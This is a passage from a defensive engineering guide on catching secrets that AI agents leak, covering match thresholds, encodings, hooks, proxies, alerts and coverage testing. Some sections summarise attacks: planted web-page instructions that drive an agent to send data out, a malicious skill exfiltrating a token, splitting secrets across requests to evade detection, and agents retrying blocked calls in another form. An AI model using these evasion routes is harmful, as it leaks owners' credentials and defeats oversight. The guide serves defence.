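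When decoding reaches a limit or fails with an error, the software should record the item as incomplete, not clean. Otherwise the largest and most complicated items would get the least scrutiny. If the destination is approved for that kind of file, the software can let the item through and log which limit it reached. It should hold anything else until a person or a slower, more thorough scan has checked it. If harmless items often reach a limit, the team should raise it or handle that file type separately.

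## Setting the match rule and limiting false alarms

A match rule sets how much of a value must appear in outbound text before the check raises an alarm. If very short strings count as matches, harmless text will often trigger alarms by coincidence. If only complete values count, a copy with a few characters missing gets through.

### How often a match occurs by chance

In random text, the expected number of chance matches is:

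positions × patterns × (alphabet size)^(−match length)

The positions are the places in the text where a match could start, the patterns are the search strings, and the alphabet size is the number of different characters the text can contain. A random digit matches a given digit one time in ten, so each extra digit in the pattern makes a chance match ten times rarer.

| Random text | Patterns | Match length | Expected chance matches |
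|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits | 1 | 4 | about 1 |
| 10,000 digits | 1 | 8 | about 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 base64 characters | 1,000 | 4 | about 60 |
| 1,000,000 base64 characters | 1,000 | 8 | about 0.000004 |

A four-digit code can start at 9,997 places in 10,000 digits and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching at each, so about one match is expected by chance. In the base64 example, checking a thousand patterns at a million positions takes a billion comparisons. There are about 16.8 million four-character base64 strings, so about 60 of those comparisons should match by chance.

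The required match length affects the number of chance matches far more than the volume of data does. Doubling the traffic or the watch list doubles that number, but requiring one more base64 character divides it by 64. The check also searches normalised copies and decoded text, which adds positions where a chance match can occur, but requiring one extra character usually offsets the increase.

### Why real text is worse than random text

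In *Why is "fortran" censored in the log display?*, a developer called mathomp4 asked why GitHub Actions was hiding that word in his build log. Another user guessed that one of mathomp4's stored secrets contained it. mathomp4 had recently added a login for Docker Hub, a service that distributes packaged software, and his user name there was apparently "fortran". GitHub masks every stored secret that a job prints, whether or not the value is sensitive.

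By the formula, a million random lower-case letters would contain "fortran" about 0.0001 times, but the build log of a Fortran project may contain the word many times. The six-digit code `202611` would also match every date in November 2026 that a program writes without hyphens.

mathomp4 remarked that the masking could make "a very inefficient attack on secrets", because the gap in the log tells a reader what the secret is. It is more efficient with short values. Microsoft's *Azure Pipelines* release notes give the example of a date in which the year appears as `202***`, from which anyone can work out that the secret is 3. A check that blocks an agent's messages can reveal a short value in the same way to anyone who sees which messages it blocks.

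*Masking of one character secrets mangle output*, a bug report for Jenkins, another build service, describes the extreme case. When the secret was the single letter "a", the log had asterisks between almost all characters, even in words without an "a". An empty search string would have this effect because it matches everywhere. Software that builds encoded forms can produce an empty string by accident, since the base64 length formula gives zero characters for a one-byte value at alignment 1. The software should discard any string below the minimum length before adding it to the search.

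### Deriving a minimum length

Rearranging the formula gives the shortest safe match:

minimum length = log(positions × patterns ÷ tolerated matches) ÷ log(alphabet size), rounded up

Suppose that an organisation's agents send 100,000 items a day with an average of 1,000 characters each, which makes 100 million positions. The check has 1,000 patterns, and the team will accept one chance match in 1,000 days. The figure inside the first logarithm is then 10¹⁴, and the minimum depends on the alphabet:

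| Characters in the search string | Alphabet size | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 14 |
| Hex | 16 | 12 |
| Lower-case letters | 26 | 10 |
| Base64 | 64 | 8 |
| Any keyboard character except the space | 94 | 8 |

The figure for digits is conservative because the calculation treats all outbound text as random digits. If only one character in a hundred belongs to a long run of digits, twelve digits are enough.

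A password of eight random keyboard characters therefore meets the minimum. Its encoded forms do too, since its hex form has 16 characters and its base64 search strings have ten. The software should count characters after removing separators, which still leaves ten in the example value `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!`.

Length alone would not exclude a long ordinary word, so when a value joins the list, the software can search for it in a sample of recent harmless traffic, excluding traffic to the value's approved destinations. If the value appears in the sample, the software should treat it like a short one. This test would have caught "fortran" once the sample included a few build logs.

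Build services also set minimum lengths, though they differ on the number. GitLab's *Simple masking of protected variables in logs*, the original design for its masking feature, proposed "some minimal length, like 8 characters", and enough randomness to exclude a variable that is just a word. GitLab now refuses to mask anything shorter than eight characters. A later request, *Explain why masked CI variable value length must be at least 8*, asks developers to fix the error message, which does not mention masking as the reason for the limit.

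CircleCI, another build service, masks values of five or more characters, except "true" and "false". With the traffic above, a value of five random keyboard characters would match by chance about 14 times a day. The two exclusions also don't cover other words that are common in logs. According to CircleCI's help page, the service masks its own name in logs when a customer has stored `circleci` as the name of a chat channel.

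### What to do with shorter values

Some short values need no protection. In the forum thread *Unable to create masked variable because*, a GitLab user could not mask a seven-character user name. Someone replied that the password was the secret, not the user name. It is better to remove such entries from the watch list than to find a way to search for them.

For a short value that needs protection, such as a PIN, the check can require a field name nearby. Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, masks the contents of any field whose name is on a list that includes `password`, `token` and `api_key`, regardless of the value's length. Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types* describes a related Purview setting that limits the distance between a number and supporting text such as "SSN". If one position in 1,000 is close enough to a suitable name,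 requiring a name nearby reduces chance matches as much as three extra digits would. However, the check will miss a PIN that the agent sends without a field name nearby.

For personal data, a rule can also require several fields from one person's record to appear together. A first name and surname alone match many harmless documents. Trellix's *Exact data matching*, a manual for a DLP product, warns that requiring any two of four such fields can cause many false alarms, and recommends requiring three. A full name would then match only if it appeared with another field, such as a card number.

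The team can also limit the search to the channels where a leak would do most harm. If the text were random digits, a four-digit PIN could match 10,000 times across all 100 million daily positions, but only once in twenty outside emails of 500 characters each. Those emails will be mostly letters, so the real number should be much lower unless the PIN resembles a year.

The most reliable protection is to keep the PIN out of the session by having the tool software insert it after the model writes the tool call. If the service allows it, the owner can instead replace the PIN with a long random credential, which the check can search for normally.

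### Matching part of a value

A program that shortens a long line might send only `Qz7-Lm4-Xp`. A search for the whole example value finds nothing, yet a thief who knew the password's length would need at most 94² = 8,836 guesses for the last two characters. Partial matching catches such copies by searching for every run of a fixed length within the value. Each run is called a window. With a window of eight characters, the example value has five:

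- `Qz7-Lm4-`
- `z7-Lm4-X`
- `7-Lm4-Xp`
- `-Lm4-Xp9`
- `Lm4-Xp9!`

The shortened copy contains the first three windows. Any copied run of eight or more characters contains at least one window, so the check will find it.

A value of n characters has n−w+1 windows of length w, and each window needs its own encoded forms. With nine search strings per window, the example value needs 45 strings instead of 9. A 40-character key has 33 windows and needs 297 strings, so fifty such keys need 14,850. Aho–Corasick can still search for them all in one pass. The list is 33 times longer than one with only complete values, but requiring matches to be one base64 character longer would more than offset the extra chance matches.

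For long keys, the software can store only some of the windows. If it keeps one starting at every s-th character, it will still catch any copied run of at least w+s−1 characters. For a 40-character key and a window of eight:

| Windows stored | Number | Search strings | Shortest run always caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | 33 | 297 | 8 characters |
| Every fourth | 9 | 81 | 11 characters |
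| Every eighth | 5 | 45 | 15 characters |

The window should be at least as long as the minimum for its alphabet. Its maximum length depends on how much of the secret can safely leak. With eight-character windows, seven characters of the 12-character example password can leak undetected. The other five have about 7.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can try quickly if the thief has a stolen hash to test guesses against. If seven characters of a random 40-character key leak, the remaining 33 are too many to guess. Long keys can therefore have longer or fewer windows, but a short password needs windows close to the minimum length.

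The window must also be longer than any part the value shares with harmless text. Pourali, Samarasinghe and Mannan (2022) faced a version of this problem in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a study of what Android apps send out. Their software recorded data as the apps encrypted it, then searched network traffic for the encrypted output, which could leave in pieces. They assumed the encryption used 16-byte blocks. Because identical blocks can occur in unrelated data, they searched for 18-byte pieces, so that a match had to cover more than one block.

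With access keys, the shared part is usually the provider's prefix. A window wholly within the prefix would match every key of that type, including the dummy keys in documentation. A window partly within it has fewer random characters to tell one key from another, so the software should start its windows after the prefix. Windows also suit passphrases poorly, because ordinary text can contain the same words. In `blue-harbour-lamp`, for example, the eight-character window `harbour-` also occurs in "harbour-side". The software can test each window against harmless traffic and drop those that match, much as Shapira and colleagues removed phrases that also appeared in non-confidential documents.

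Azure Pipelines avoids these problems by not matching parts of secrets. Microsoft's *Set secret variables* explains that if `abc123` is a secret, the service will not mask `abc`, because masking such short pieces would make logs unreadable. That is a good argument against three-character windows, but a much weaker one against matching eight random characters, which hardly ever appear in a log by accident.

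### Why a low false alarm rate can still be too high

Suppose that an organisation's agents send 100,000 items a day, one of which contains a real leak. The check has a 95% chance of catching that leak and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day and 0.95 true ones on average. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) = 0.94%

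Someone who investigated every alarm would find a real leak about once in 106 attempts. Catching every leak would raise precision only to 0.99%, whereas reducing false alarms has a much larger effect:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 49% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 90% |

One leak a day is a pessimistic assumption. If there were one every thirty days, precision would be only 3% at a false alarm rate of 0.001%.

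Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms from network intrusion detection software false. He assumed a small site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If the software caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one per 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond. He acknowledged that the probabilities were his own estimates, but the conclusion holds whenever harmless events greatly outnumber harmful ones.

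Known-value matching can reach very low false-alarm rates because its false alarms have identifiable causes. With the minimum lengths above, random coincidence causes about one false alarm every 1,000 days. The rest come mainly from ordinary words on the watch list and from legitimate uses that nobody has added to the approved destinations. One bad entry can cause most of a day's alarms, so counting alarms by identifier will quickly reveal it. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false alarms deserve the same depth of analysis as true ones.

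Checks that produce a score, such as a similarity between 0 and 1, also need a threshold. Chauhan and Revankar set theirs with split conformal calibration, which uses the scores of reserved harmless outputs. If future traffic resembles those outputs, this keeps the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. With n outputs, the lowest limit the method can support is 1/(n+1), so a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 100,000 outputs.

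### Alarms on anything that looks encoded

Some tools raise an alarm whenever text looks encoded, without comparing it to known values. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor for groups of agents that uses a language model to label sensitive data. Its instructions to the model count any base64 longer than 20 characters as sensitive. This can catch a secret that nobody registered, but agents send a great deal of encoded text in ordinary work:

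- images and other attachments, which email and many web services carry in base64 (a 100,000-byte picture becomes about 133,000 characters);
- file hashes and commit identifiers, usually in hex;
- checksums in the lists of software packages that a project uses, often in base64;
- signed tokens, such as JWTs;
- public certificates and digital signatures;
- compressed files;
- search terms in web addresses, especially in languages other than English.

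Signed tokens are harmless only when sent to the service that accepts them, because anyone else who receives one may be able to use it. The other items can go almost anywhere without risk if they contain no secret.

If 5% of the 100,000 daily items contained harmless encoded content like this, a rule that flagged all encoded text would raise 5,000 false alarms a day. Even if it always caught the day's one real leak, its precision would be 0.02%. Known-value matching would produce almost no false alarms on the same content. Searching the picture's 133,000 characters for 1,000 eight-character patterns would produce about 0.0000005 chance matches.

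The alarms also differ in how much work they leave for the responder. Palo Alto Networks' *Base64 High Entropy String detected in code* documents a rule that flags random-looking base64 in source code and rates the finding as low severity. The responder must work out from variable names and nearby code which service the string belongs to. If that fails, the advice is to treat the string as critical and compare it with the organisation's own passwords and keys. Known-value matching makes that comparison before it raises an alarm, and the watch list already identifies the matched credential and its source.

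Looking encoded is therefore a better reason to decode the text and search it again than to raise an alarm. If the decoded text contains neither a registered value nor anything in a known key format, the software can log the item without alerting anyone.

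## Placing the check and acting on a match

A check can stop a leak only if it runs before the text leaves the session. It can run in a hook before each tool call, in a proxy that carries network traffic, or in a filter on replies and logs. None of these covers every outbound channel, so most deployments need more than one.

| Place | Text it sees | What it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
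| Hook on tool calls | The tool's name and arguments as the model wrote them, including file contents and commit messages | Anything the tool reads, adds or computes while it runs | Agent software that supports hooks, and a hook that covers every tool |
| Network proxy | Hostnames and, if it can decrypt the traffic, full addresses, headers and bodies | Local file writes, local commits and traffic that goes around it | Decrypted traffic, and a network with no other way out |
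| Filter on replies and logs | Text for users, other agents, stored memory and logs | Tool calls and network requests | One point in the software that all this text passes through |

### Before the tool runs

A hook is a program that the agent software runs at a fixed point. Claude Code's PreToolUse hook runs after the model has created a tool's arguments and before the tool starts, according to Anthropic. The hook receives the arguments as JSON and can refuse the call, ask the user or change the arguments. It also runs on tool calls by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts, and on calls to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents outside tools.

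A small mistake in a hook's filter can stop the hook from running. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, the filter for every tool on a server called "memory" is `mcp__memory__.*`, and the shorter `mcp__memory` matches none of them. A secrets check is safer with no filter, because the hook then runs for every tool.

If a hook depends on an MCP server that isn't connected, Claude Code reports an error and lets the tool call continue, but if the server responds and Claude Code can't read the response, it refuses the call. A team should therefore switch off its own check in a test and see whether tool calls still go through.

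### Why the sent bytes can differ from the tool call

Suppose the model writes the command `notify --key "$DB_PASSWORD"`. The tool call that the hook checks contains the environment variable's name but not its value, `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!`. The shell substitutes the value when the command runs.

If the watch list gives `DB_PASSWORD` as the source of a registered value, the hook can treat any command that names the variable as if it contained the password. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, expands variables and decodes encoded parts before inspecting a command. This works for simple substitutions, but a hook can't generally know what a script will produce without running it.

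Ordinary tools also change text, for example by percent-encoding a web address or base64-encoding an attachment. An upload tool that receives a file name sends the file's contents, which the hook never received.

Sometimes no tool call precedes the leak. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a malicious Claude Code skill, a package of instructions that the agent can load. Researchers at Datadog, the monitoring company that published the article, reproduced the attack in a controlled test. While Claude Code was preparing the skill's text for the model, commands in the skill fetched a GitHub token and sent it to the attacker. The model later refused to run the skill, but the token had already been sent. A hook on the model's tool calls would probably have missed this too, but a proxy could have inspected the request.

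A hook can also catch leaks that a proxy can't. Waldrep's *What Pipelock Inspects, And What Tool Policy Inspects Instead* gives the example of a tool that takes screenshots. The web address in the tool call is readable text, so a rule can block the screenshot of a sensitive page. A proxy receives only the image data that the agent later uploads.

### What a proxy needs

A proxy can read what the tools actually send, but most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. An ordinary proxy can see the hostname of an encrypted connection but can't read the data it passes on. Joshua Waldrep, who develops an open-source proxy for agents called Pipelock, describes two ways to read that data in *4 Ways Your AI Coding Agent Exfiltrates Secrets* (Waldrep, 2026). The proxy can decrypt the traffic, scan it and encrypt it again, if the operator installs the proxy's certificate on the agent's machine. Or the agent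 can send its request to the proxy, which scans it and then makes the request on the agent's behalf.

The hostname needs a separate check. A program must look up a host's address before connecting to it, and that lookup may reach a name server that a stranger runs. If the hostname contains a secret, the secret leaves with the lookup even if the proxy then blocks the connection. Waldrep therefore recommends searching the hostname for secrets before looking it up.

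Programs can also ignore proxy settings, so the operator has to block every other route to the internet. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes this design, in which the agent holds the secrets and can reach the network only through a proxy that holds none. Known-value matching weakens that separation because the proxy needs the watch list. The operator can keep the list in a separate process that receives text from the proxy and returns only the identifier and position of each match. An attacker who took over the proxy could still read credentials in passing traffic, but could not copy the whole list.

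### Replies and logs

Filtering only the agent's replies would have missed most of the leaks that Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) report in *Silent Egress*. They asked an agent built on a small open model to summarise web pages containing planted instructions, and in 423 of 480 runs it sent a request to their collection server. In 95% of the successful attacks, sensitive data left only through network requests and the reply looked harmless.

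The setup favoured the attacker because the secret was in the model's context and the standing instructions were minimal. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere, but a filter on replies would miss the same kind of leak with any model.

Replies still need a filter, and so do messages to other agents, memory writes and audit logs. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends sending all of them through the same filter. Otherwise, a secret removed from a reply can remain in the agent's stored memory and return in a later session.

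### Text that arrives in chunks

Programs often send a model's reply a few words at a time, and large uploads also travel in chunks. If a secret is split so that one chunk ends with `Qz7-Lm` and the next begins with `4-Xp9!`, searching each chunk alone misses it. The check has to keep the end of each chunk and search it together with the next one.

If L is the length of the longest form on the list, the check should keep the last L−1 characters. A string that crosses a chunk boundary has at least one character in the new chunk, so at most L−1 are in the old one. For a percent-encoded value, L has to count the encoded characters, even though the check decodes them before searching. A 40-byte value with every byte percent-encoded takes 120 characters, so the check keeps 119.

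Some escapes are longer, such as JSON's, which can turn each character of the value into six, or forty ordinary letters into 240. Line breaks and other separators also add length. It is simpler to normalise the text as it arrives and count L in the normalised copy, but the software then also has to keep any incomplete code, such as `%2`, until the rest arrives.

Keeping a copy of the end of the old chunk lets the software detect the leak but not prevent it. If the software has already forwarded those characters, most of the secret may have been sent by the time the match is complete. To block the leak, the software must hold them back until it has searched the next chunk. If the reply arrives at 200 characters per second, holding back 119 characters delays it by about 0.6 seconds. When the stream ends, the software searches what remains and releases it if nothing matches.

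Aho–Corasick can shorten the delay because its current position in the tree shows how many of the latest characters could be the start of a search string. The software needs to hold back only those characters, usually no more than a few in ordinary text.

### Values that leave in pieces

A value can also leave over several tool calls, in pieces too small to match. Lan and colleagues tested planted instructions that told the agent to send a secret in four parts. The share of runs in which the first request leaked sensitive data fell from 0.967 to 0.263.

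Part of that drop came from failed attacks. By the study's run counts, the agent contacted the collection server in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret whole. The study also reports a rate of 0.158 for the first three requests, which is impossible under its own definition because a leak in the first request also counts as a leak in the first three. The experiment shows that splitting the secret makes each request harder to recognise, but its numbers don't reliably show how much harder.

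To catch a secret split across several requests, Pipelock keeps a record of what each session has sent. Waldrep's *One request looks clean. Five requests leak your AWS key* describes how version 1.2.0 did this. It is the developer's own account and gives no measured detection or false alarm rates.

Pipelock uses two methods, a fragment buffer and a randomness budget. Both identify a session by the agent's name and the IP address its requests come from, and both cover the last five minutes.

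Pipelock's **fragment buffer** stores up to 64 KB of what the session has sent. Pipelock adds each new request and searches the joined text before forwarding the request. It keeps the names of URL fields separate from their values, so that pieces of a key split across either one join up. Pipelock can block a request that completes a key in a known format.

In Waldrep's example, an agent sends a 20-character access key in five equal parts. Pipelock blocks the fifth request, but the first 16 characters have already left, so his statement that "nothing leaves the proxy" is true only of the final part.

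Known-value matching with windows can block a leak sooner than a search for the complete value. Suppose an agent sends the example value in three pieces of four characters. A search for the complete value would block only the third piece, leaving a thief with 94⁴, or about 78 million, possibilities for the last four characters. With eight-character windows, the check would block the second piece, because `Qz7-Lm4-` is already a match, and the thief would have only four characters. A test of this kind of leak should count how many of the value's characters got out over the whole session.

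A thousand sessions with full buffers need about 66 MB of memory. Pipelock also searches the joined text again for every request, which takes more processing than searching only the new request. False alarms should be rare for long values, but joining unrelated text can create a short value by chance. A full buffer of random digits has about a 6% chance of containing a particular six-digit code.

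**The randomness budget** adds up the Shannon entropy of everything the session sends and reacts when the total passes 4,096 bits. Waldrep equates this with roughly 500 characters of random data, which is correct for random bytes at eight bits each. A base64 character carries at most six bits, so it takes at least 683 of them to pass the limit.

Waldrep's claim that normal agent traffic stays well under the limit is doubtful if Pipelock multiplies each payload's length by its entropy per character, as his figure implies. At the 3.5 to 4.0 bits per character that NL Protocol gives for English, 1,000 to 1,200 characters of ordinary prose would use up a session's budget. The example password would use only 41 bits, or 1% of the budget, so the method can reveal a bulk transfer but not the loss of one password.

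The budget needs little memory because it stores totals instead of text. Its main drawback is false alarms, which Waldrep says source code, signed tokens and random identifiers can trigger. He therefore describes the default response as a warning, but his sample settings block the request, so a team should check which action its own configuration uses.

Both methods depend on recognising that two requests belong to the same session. If the agent's IP address changes, the pieces it sends go into separate buffers. If two agents share a name and an address, their traffic mixes and they share one budget. The name is also unreliable if the agent supplies it. According to Pipelock's documentation for version 3.7.0, as copied on Glama, a directory of agent tools, such a name serves only as a label. To give an agent its own policy, the operator has to tie its identity to a network address or a dedicated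 port. An agent check can avoid much of this trouble by using a session identifier that the agent software assigns, with subagents sharing their parent's buffer.

Waldrep notes a limitation: if the agent encodes pieces of a secret separately, joining the encoded pieces does not restore the original secret. The check can decode each piece before adding it to a second buffer. It can also keep a separate buffer for each destination and field, so that unrelated values sent elsewhere do not end up between two pieces. To catch pieces that leave hours apart, the check needs a longer window. If the secret values are known, it can store which parts of each value have left, which takes far less memory than keeping all the text.

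### Judging a match against approved destinations

A database password has to reach the database, so finding it in outbound text does not prove a leak. In its experiments, *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of prompt injection, counts the test secret as leaked if the agent sends it to any host except the trusted one or includes it in a reply. A watch list applies the same idea to each value separately.

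The record for the example value approves one destination, the login field of `db.internal.example`. These two invented calls both contain the password:

| | Allowed call | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `db_connect` | `http_post` |
| Destination | `db.internal.example` | `notes.example` |
| Field | Login password | Request body |
| Text | `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!` | `YXBwOlF6Ny1MbTQtWHA5IQ==` |
| Match | `db-password-01`, plain | `db-password-01`, base64 at alignment 1 |
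| Decision | The host and field are both approved | The host is not approved |

The check would also block the password in a comment field on `db.internal.example`, because the database might store it where other people can read it. The check should compare the full hostname, since a partial comparison would accept `db.internal.example.other.example`. If the server redirects the request, the check has to run on the new destination before the tool sends anything there.

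Approval for a host doesn't cover sending it every secret. An agent may have good reason to post to a note-taking service, but not to put a cloud key in the note. Pipelock 3.7.0 has a built-in rule that lets a provider's key through to the service that issued it but blocks it elsewhere.

The team needs to decide separately how to handle requests to the service that runs the model. Once a tool result containing a password is in the context, a proxy will find the password in every request to that service. The team can allow the service to receive the password, or replace it with a placeholder before the text reaches the model. Pipelock can do this with placeholders such as `<pl:aws-access-key:1>`, so the model can still see what kind of value was there.

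Some designs never give the agent the credential. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, the agent sends each request to a separate program on the same machine. That program adds the key and forwards the request to the service. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a similar local broker that also limits which actions the agent can take with a credential. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

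When a separate program adds the key to the agent's requests, the check should come before that program. The agent has no legitimate reason to send the key anywhere, so the key's record needs no approved destinations. A check placed after the program would find the key in every normal request. An attacker who controls the agent can still ask the program to use the key, so this arrangement protects better against theft than against misuse.

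### Choosing a response

Blocking is the best default when a credential is going to an unapproved destination, because a false alarm usually wastes only some time, while a leaked key has to be replaced. AWS recommends blocking for credentials and private keys, and masking for most other sensitive data. According to Help Net Security, Pipelock also blocks by default when a scan times out or when it can't read a compressed body. This stops content it couldn't fully scan from getting through, but it also blocks some harmless traffic.

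When a Claude Code hook refuses a call, the model receives the reason. If the message is vague, the model may retry the call in another form to finish its task. A more useful message might be "`db-password-01` may be used only through `db_connect`", which gives the model a permitted way to continue without repeating the password.

**Redaction** suits replies and logs, where the rest of the text is still useful. It is riskier in tool calls. If the check replaces a password with a placeholder in a file the agent is writing, the program that reads the file may fail in a confusing way.

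Redaction has to cover the whole encoded run, not just the characters that matched. In the refused call, the matching string is `F6Ny1MbTQtWHA5I`. Removing only those 15 characters leaves `YXBwOl` at the front and `Q==` at the end. The front decodes to the user name, a colon and the first four bits of the password, and the end contains the password's last two bits.

Six leftover bits help a thief only slightly, but the text left after redaction can reveal much more when an agent encodes an entire configuration file. The check may recognise one registered password in the file, while the text on either side decodes to others that nobody registered. The software should therefore remove the entire encoded run, including padding and any line breaks inside it. If encodings are nested, it should remove the outermost run. In streamed text, the software has to hold back the beginning of the run as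 well as the possible match.

**Asking a person** works when the destination is plausible but not listed in the record, such as a new server for the same database. Lan and colleagues argue that asking about every network request doesn't scale, because it removes much of the benefit of automation and users often can't tell a malicious request from a legitimate one. Questions about known-value matches are rarer and easier to answer, because the check can show the database's owner that `db-password-01` is about to go to `notes.example`, which is enough information to decide. If nobody answers in time, the check should refuse the call.

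**Ending the session** makes sense when the match is a canary value, when the agent tries again after a refusal, or when a secret is leaving in pieces. The planted instruction and the secret are probably both still in the context, so the next call may be another attempt. Doing so loses unfinished work and can interrupt a task halfway through a change. Before ending the session, the software should save its record of it for investigation, with sensitive values removed.

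**Replacing the secret** is necessary whenever a usable part of it has reached an unapproved destination, even if the check blocked the rest. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists the places where a credential can be copied inside an agent system, including conversation history, logs, stored memory, generated code and error messages. Finding and deleting every copy is unreliable, but cancelling the old credential makes them all useless. Cancelling it also interrupts any program that still uses it, so the owner has to update those programs. Personal data usually can't be replaced, which is a reason to block it earlier.

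### What the alert should contain

An alert should name the value by its identifier and never repeat it. For the refused call, it might read:

`db-password-01 | base64, alignment 1 | http_post body to notes.example | blocked | session 4817, call 22`

The alert contains an identifier instead of the password, so people can see what happened without learning the password, and those with permission can look up the identifier in the watch list. If the alert contained the password, the check would add a new copy to a log that many people can read and that other systems may store for years. If the check also scanned that log, it would find the password there and raise another alert.

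The alert should also leave out the encoded form, any hash of a short value, and the text around the match, which may hold other secrets. Pipelock records how many values it redacted in each category instead of the values themselves.

AWS recommends logging the data type, action and destination for every filtering decision, and raising an alarm when the detection rate rises. The log should therefore include the matches that the check allowed. If someone takes control of an agent that normally sends a password to its database ten times a day, the log might show that password a thousand times, even though every destination was approved.

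Investigators also need to know what led up to the match. Levine and colleagues linked prompts that looked like data theft attempts to sensitive tool results from the same session. This revealed a possible path for a leak but did not show that anything had left. A known-value match on an outbound request shows that the value was about to leave and where it was going. The watch list also identifies the tool call that first brought the value in. Levine and colleagues also recommend recording the person and the agent separately, because requests an agent makes with a developer's credentials can otherwise look like the developer's own.

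## Testing coverage and reading the published results

A team can find what its check misses by sending made-up secrets through it in every form and on every channel the check should cover. Coverage is the share of these form and channel combinations that the check detects. The team also has to measure the false alarm rate, because a check that flagged everything would have perfect coverage.

### Designing the test

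A reasonable first test uses 20 values, 12 forms and 5 channels, which makes 1,200 cases. The channels might be tool-call arguments, web addresses, request bodies, file writes and replies. Each form can expose a different fault:

| Form | Fault that a miss may reveal |
|---|---|
| Plain | The value is not registered, or the channel is not checked |
| Separators changed | No normalisation |
| Reversed | No reversed string on the list |
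| Hex in capitals | A search that depends on letter case |
| Hex in pairs with colons | Colons left in the normalised text |
| Base64, alignment 0 | No base64 strings at all |
| Base64, alignment 1 | Only one base64 string per value |
| Base64, alignment 2 | Wrong trimming |
| Base64 with a line break inside the value | Line breaks left in the normalised text |
| Base64 of two-byte text | No strings for Windows-style text |
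| Percent-encoding of every character | No decoding of web addresses |
| Base64 applied twice | No second round of decoding |

The test values should differ in ways that affect their encodings. Their lengths should cover all three remainders when divided by three, since length affects where base64 strings need trimming. One value should contain a question mark, which can make the URL-safe form differ from standard base64. Another should contain an accented letter, and a third should span several lines. None should ever have been a working credential, because the test will copy them into files and logs.

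A script can do most of this testing without a language model. It passes each case to the hook, proxy or reply filter in the usual format, and the team can rerun it after every software change. But a script can't show whether the agent's real tools send text without passing it through the check, so the team also needs a few runs with a real agent and simulated destinations. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a simulation of Google's office services, including email, file storage and calendars. The simulation records the full arguments of every call in a local file, so testers can search it for secrets without sending anything to a real service.

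In those runs, the values should enter the session as real secrets do, for example in a file that the agent opens. Adding them directly to the watch list tests the search but not the registration. Using different values for different sources also helps. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant separate canary values in environment variables, files and tool inputs, so that any match also identifies the source of the leaked text.

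The harmless set should resemble the agent's ordinary traffic, including encoded content such as pictures and signed tokens, so that the test shows how the check handles legitimate encoding. The false alarm rate of *MIRAGE* (2026), a monitor that reads a model's internal activity, ranged from 0% with one model to 100% with another on harmless encoding tasks. The set should also include approved uses of registered values, such as the database login, and at least one registered passphrase made of ordinary words. *The Framing Gap* points out that a random canary never appears in harmless text, so a test that uses only a canary will find almost no false alarms.

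### Results for each form and channel

The 1,200 cases are divided among 60 table cells, one for each combination of form and channel, with 20 cases in each cell. The team should report the results for every cell.

Suppose a check has no string for base64 at alignment 2 but works otherwise. It misses 100 cases and still has an overall coverage of 91.7%. However, an agent that logs in as `root` always puts the password at alignment 2, so the check would never recognise that login if the agent sent it to the wrong place.

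A different fault can produce a similar average. If the team forgets to hook the file-writing tool, the check misses all 240 file-write cases and coverage is 80%. In the full table, the first fault appears as a row of zeros and the second as a column of zeros, so the team can tell whether to fix the encodings or the hook.

### How much a perfect score proves

A check that misses nothing in a test may still miss some real leaks. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. The answer is close to 3/n (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

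| Cases with no misses | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The three base64 alignments on one channel make 60 cases. If the check catches all of them, its miss rate for base64 on that channel could still be as high as about 5%. If it catches all 20 cases for a single alignment, the miss rate for that alignment could still be almost 14%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30 and advises surgeons to remember it when a report lists no complications.

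The same rule applies to false alarms. To support a claim of at most one false alarm per 100,000 items, a team needs to check about 300,000 harmless items without a single alarm. That is too many to write by hand, so the team should run the check on recorded traffic.

The rule assumes that the cases are an independent random sample of the leaks that matter, and test cases rarely are. The search is deterministic, so repeating one case 60 times adds no evidence. Faults also tend to affect a whole class of values. If 5% of an organisation's secrets belong to a class that the check can't handle, a random selection of 20 values has a 36% chance of including none of them. The team should choose some values to cover known difficulties and draw others at random to look for unknown ones. The 0.25% limit for 1,200 cases is still too low, because all the cases come from the same 20 values.

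### Common mistakes in tests

The easiest mistake is to encode each value by itself, which always puts it at alignment 0. A check that searches only for the alignment-0 string would then pass every ordinary base64 test case, but it would catch only a third of real leaks if those were spread evenly over the three alignments. The script should therefore vary the text around each value.

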